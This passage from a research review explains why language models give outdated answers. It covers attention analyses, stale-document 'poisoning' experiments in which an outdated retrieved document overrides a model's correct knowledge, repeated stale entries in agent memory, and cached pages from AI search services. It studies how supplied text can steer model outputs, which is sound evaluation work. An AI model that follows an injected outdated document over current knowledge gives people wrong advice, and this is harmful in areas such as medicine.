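Replacing vectors in late layers recovered 78.1% of the difference on average, while replacing them in early and middle layers recovered nothing. The researchers also replaced attention *keys*, which are separate from the keys of MLP layers and determine how relevant each earlier token is to the current position. Replacing the keys for the old assignments recovered 49.2% of the difference, but replacing the key for the current assignment made the result worse by 21.3%.

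This suggests that the old assignments match the question too well. But the replacement keys came from lines with a different variable name, so they should match the question less well. The experiment shows that this match affects the answer, but it does less to explain why the model doesn't answer with the current assignment.

In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the researchers could test every attention head. One head gave the current assignment a matching score 1.70 above the strongest old one when the model answered correctly, but 0.26 below it when the model gave an old value. The share of the head's attention on the current assignment fell from 0.75 to 0.40 in those errors, but the information it could copy from that assignment supported the right answer almost as strongly (0.64, compared with 0.67). Removing the heads that favored old values corrected 38.4% of errors, while removing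 random sets of heads corrected 8.7%.

Text after the update also mattered in Pythia. Copying in the right key for the current assignment fixed 93% of failures when the question came right after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation came in between. Over the same stretch, the probe's average probability for the current value fell from 0.81 to 0.35, so selection was not the only problem; the current value also became harder to read.

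### How several old values can outweigh the current one

A model turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. For an entry with score s, the share is

a = e^s / Σ e^(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the entries. Suppose the current value has a score of 1.2 and four old values have 0.5 each:

| Entry | Score | e^s | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 1.2 | 3.32 | 33.5% |
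| Each old value | 0.5 | 1.65 | 16.6% |
| All four old values | | 6.59 | 66.5% |

The current value has the highest score but gets only a third of the attention. With a single old value, it would get 66.8%. Guo and colleagues analyze a simplified one-layer model in which each answer's probability equals its share of attention. In this example, such a model would give an old answer two times out of three, although the current value is still in the prompt and its score never changed.

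This doesn't fully explain the experiments, in which the models always produced the most probable next token. If the four old values differ, the current one has twice the share of any other, so the model should still output it. The model outputs an old value only if several entries support the same old answer or one old value's score rises above the current one's, as in the Pythia head.

More old values also create more chances for this to happen. If each had an independent 10% chance of outscoring the current value, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.9^k of prompts with k old values, or 19%, 34% and 57% for two, four and eight old values. These figures are close to the 18%, 38% and 55% of prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B gave an old answer. The match is partly luck, because the model gives the most recent old value far more often than it would if all old values had equal chances.

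Common model designs don't automatically give newer text a higher score. Many models represent position by rotating vectors, so a score rises and falls with distance like a wave. In an example by Guo and colleagues, the wave repeats every ten positions. A current value one position from the question is favored by about 6 to 1 over an old value five positions away. If both move five positions further away, the odds reverse. Real models combine many such waves and can learn to track order, so they may still learn to favor newer text.

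### Redirecting attention

If models give old values because those values receive too much attention, shifting attention to the current value should correct the answer. In selected heads, Guo and colleagues added β to the scores of the current value's tokens and subtracted it from those of the old values. In the example above, a β of 0.5 raises the current value's score to 1.7 and lowers each old value's score to 0, increasing the current value's share of attention from 33.5% to 57.8%.

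The table shows the results when the researchers adjusted β for each prompt. For comparison, they also added a plain reminder of the current value before the question.

| Model | Accuracy before | Attention redirected | Reminder added | Old answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | 514 of 541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
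| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |

At least 98% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct. Redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect, and shifting it toward the old values lowered accuracy by 4 to 28 points. This is good evidence that attention to these particular words influences the answer.

It is not yet a practical remedy, because a program first has to find the current value by matching the dialogues' fixed sentence patterns, and once it has that value it could answer the question itself. A fixed β also worked less well, correcting 208 of 487 old answers in Qwen2.5-7B and only 13 of 491 in Qwen2.5-14B.

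### What prompt updates mean for the three views

The replacement and suppression views describe what an edit does to the weights, so failures without an edit can't refute either view. But these failures make it more likely that when a prefix mentions an old answer, as Xie and colleagues' prefixes do, the model often repeats that answer by copying it from the prefix. The weights never stored the numbers in Guo and colleagues' lists as values of those variables, yet a small model often picked the old number.

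The competition view fits these failures best, because both answers are available and the wording or position of a single sentence can determine which one the model gives. But here the competition is between passages of text, and facts in the weights may not compete in the same way. A fact's strength in the weights may depend on how often it appeared in the training text, while in a prompt the number and position of mentions matter.

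Attention also carries much of the new answer to the output in edited models, so conflicts between old and new answers could share a mechanism whether the update is in the weights or the prompt. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on a fact and then its update, giving another copy both in its prompt, and checking whether removing the same attention heads corrects the old answers in both copies.

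### When an outdated document overrides a correct memory

A prompt can also supply the old fact to a model that has already learned the new one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tested this with 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policy.

The researchers first asked the medical questions without documents. Twelve models did well on changes that had been settled for years but worse on recent ones. GPT-4o's accuracy was 100% on the settled changes and 76% on the recent ones, Claude Opus 4.5's was 100% and 87%, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 97% and 61%. The two groups contain different questions, so the recent ones may also be harder for reasons other than recency.

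The main test repeated only the questions that a model had answered correctly, this time with one outdated document. The *poisoning rate* is the share of these questions that the model then no longer answered correctly. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 89% in medicine (74 of 83). It was much lower in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform rules (2 of 15), though the last two groups are very small.

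The 89% probably doesn't describe ordinary use, because the study's standard prompt labels the outdated document as the most current one and tells the model to follow it if it conflicts with prior knowledge. A model that then gives the old answer is following the prompt. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, the outdated document still changed 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers on medical questions, down from 76%, and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's, down from 66%. The researchers made this comparison only in these two small models.

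The models followed current documents just as readily. When given the up-to-date version, each of six open models gave the current medical answer to at least 86 of 87 questions. They seem to follow whatever document they receive, whether or not it is current.

In another test, the researchers kept the document and question the same and changed only the stated date of the question. The score was the rate of old answers while the advice was still valid minus the rate after it had expired, so a perfect model would score 1. Across 50 reversals, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.12 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14. When the prompt also included the expiry date, they scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Smaller models reached at most 0.42.

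The low scores may reflect gaps in what the models recall rather than bad reasoning about dates. A guideline from 2015 may still be valid in 2026, and the dates alone don't show whether it is. To answer correctly, the model has to recall that the advice changed and when. In the medical tests by Guan and colleagues, even GPT-5 rarely switched answers at the right year. A document stating that Tim Cook was Apple's chief executive until September 1, 2026, is therefore much less likely to lead to an outdated answer than one from August stating that he is chief executive.

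Favoring newer documents in the search step lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. When the dates were wrong, the search never selected the current document.

### Old entries in an agent's memory

An agent's notes can contain both an old fact and its correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the old entry does more harm than any other extra text. They gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject.

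One experiment used two sets of four statements for each of 74 questions. The first set contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the second, the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. This change lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors across the two models, the model gave the old answer.

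In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the researchers increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the newest statement was present every time.

Many of the old statements are true in the real world, while the new ones are invented. In one example, the old statement is that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the new one is that Thomas Kyd did. Both the prompt and the model's training therefore supported the old answer. Training may have made the models more likely to give the old answer when the old statement was in the prompt, but it was not enough on its own, since both models always gave the new answer when the old statement was absent. Reversing the order, so that the true statement is the newer one, would show how much of the effect comes from training.

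An agent can also add outdated entries to its own memory by saving notes based on an old one. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an agent retrieved the same old claim six times and saved a new note based on it each time. The researchers then added a verified correction. DeepSeek V4 Flash still gave the old answer to between 19.5% and 23.2% of 190 questions, depending on the memory system. When the agent retrieved the claim six times without saving new notes, the rate was zero.

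When several entries in the prompt support the same old answer, their shares of attention can add up. Repetition can also cause errors earlier, because a memory system retrieves only a few entries. Copies of the old claim can take so many of those places that the correction never reaches the prompt, in which case the model hasn't ignored it.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by allowing only one entry per original source, excluding entries that a correction had replaced, and checking the final answer against the correction. The rate of old answers, averaged over the memory systems, fell from 10.6% to 2.8%. But when the correction was missing or unreliable, the method lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, because it removed old information without a reliable replacement.

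### Old pages from search services

Even with web search, a model may get outdated text because the search service may supply an old copy of a page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* on websites they controlled. They put random codes on their pages, asked AI search services about them, changed the pages, and asked again. No model could have learned the codes in training, and the researchers could see from the server's log whether a service had requested the page again.

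OpenAI's service began giving updated answers about 30 minutes after a change, while Anthropic's and xAI's could keep giving outdated ones for a day or more. The researchers also asked about public pages showing a number that only increases, such as a count of blocks in a cryptocurrency's ledger. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, while xAI's were eight hours behind and Anthropic's eleven. Google's were almost always current.

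After fetching the new version of a page, OpenAI's service still quoted the old one in answer to about 60% of follow-up questions. Anthropic's service never did this. xAI's did it for 2% of follow-up questions about pages that had first returned an error and then been repaired.

The model probably never received the new page, even though the error looks like stale binding. The outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens than the updated ones and took less time, whereas a prompt containing both versions would probably have used more tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that the service answers from a stored copy and uses the new page only to refresh that copy for the next question. This is an inference, since they can't see inside the service. If they are right, the caching is at fault, and a model that was better at choosing between old and new text would make the same mistake.

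Someone who asks a search service who runs Apple and gets "Tim Cook" can't tell whether the service failed to supply the update or the model failed to use it. A tester needs to see the text the model received. If the text doesn't mention Ternus's appointment, the search or the cache failed, and the answer shouldn't count toward the model's outdated-answer rate. If it does, the model failed to use the update. Anthropic's API returns the fetched text and the time of the fetch, so testers can make this check, but none of the services shows ordinary users how old a page is.
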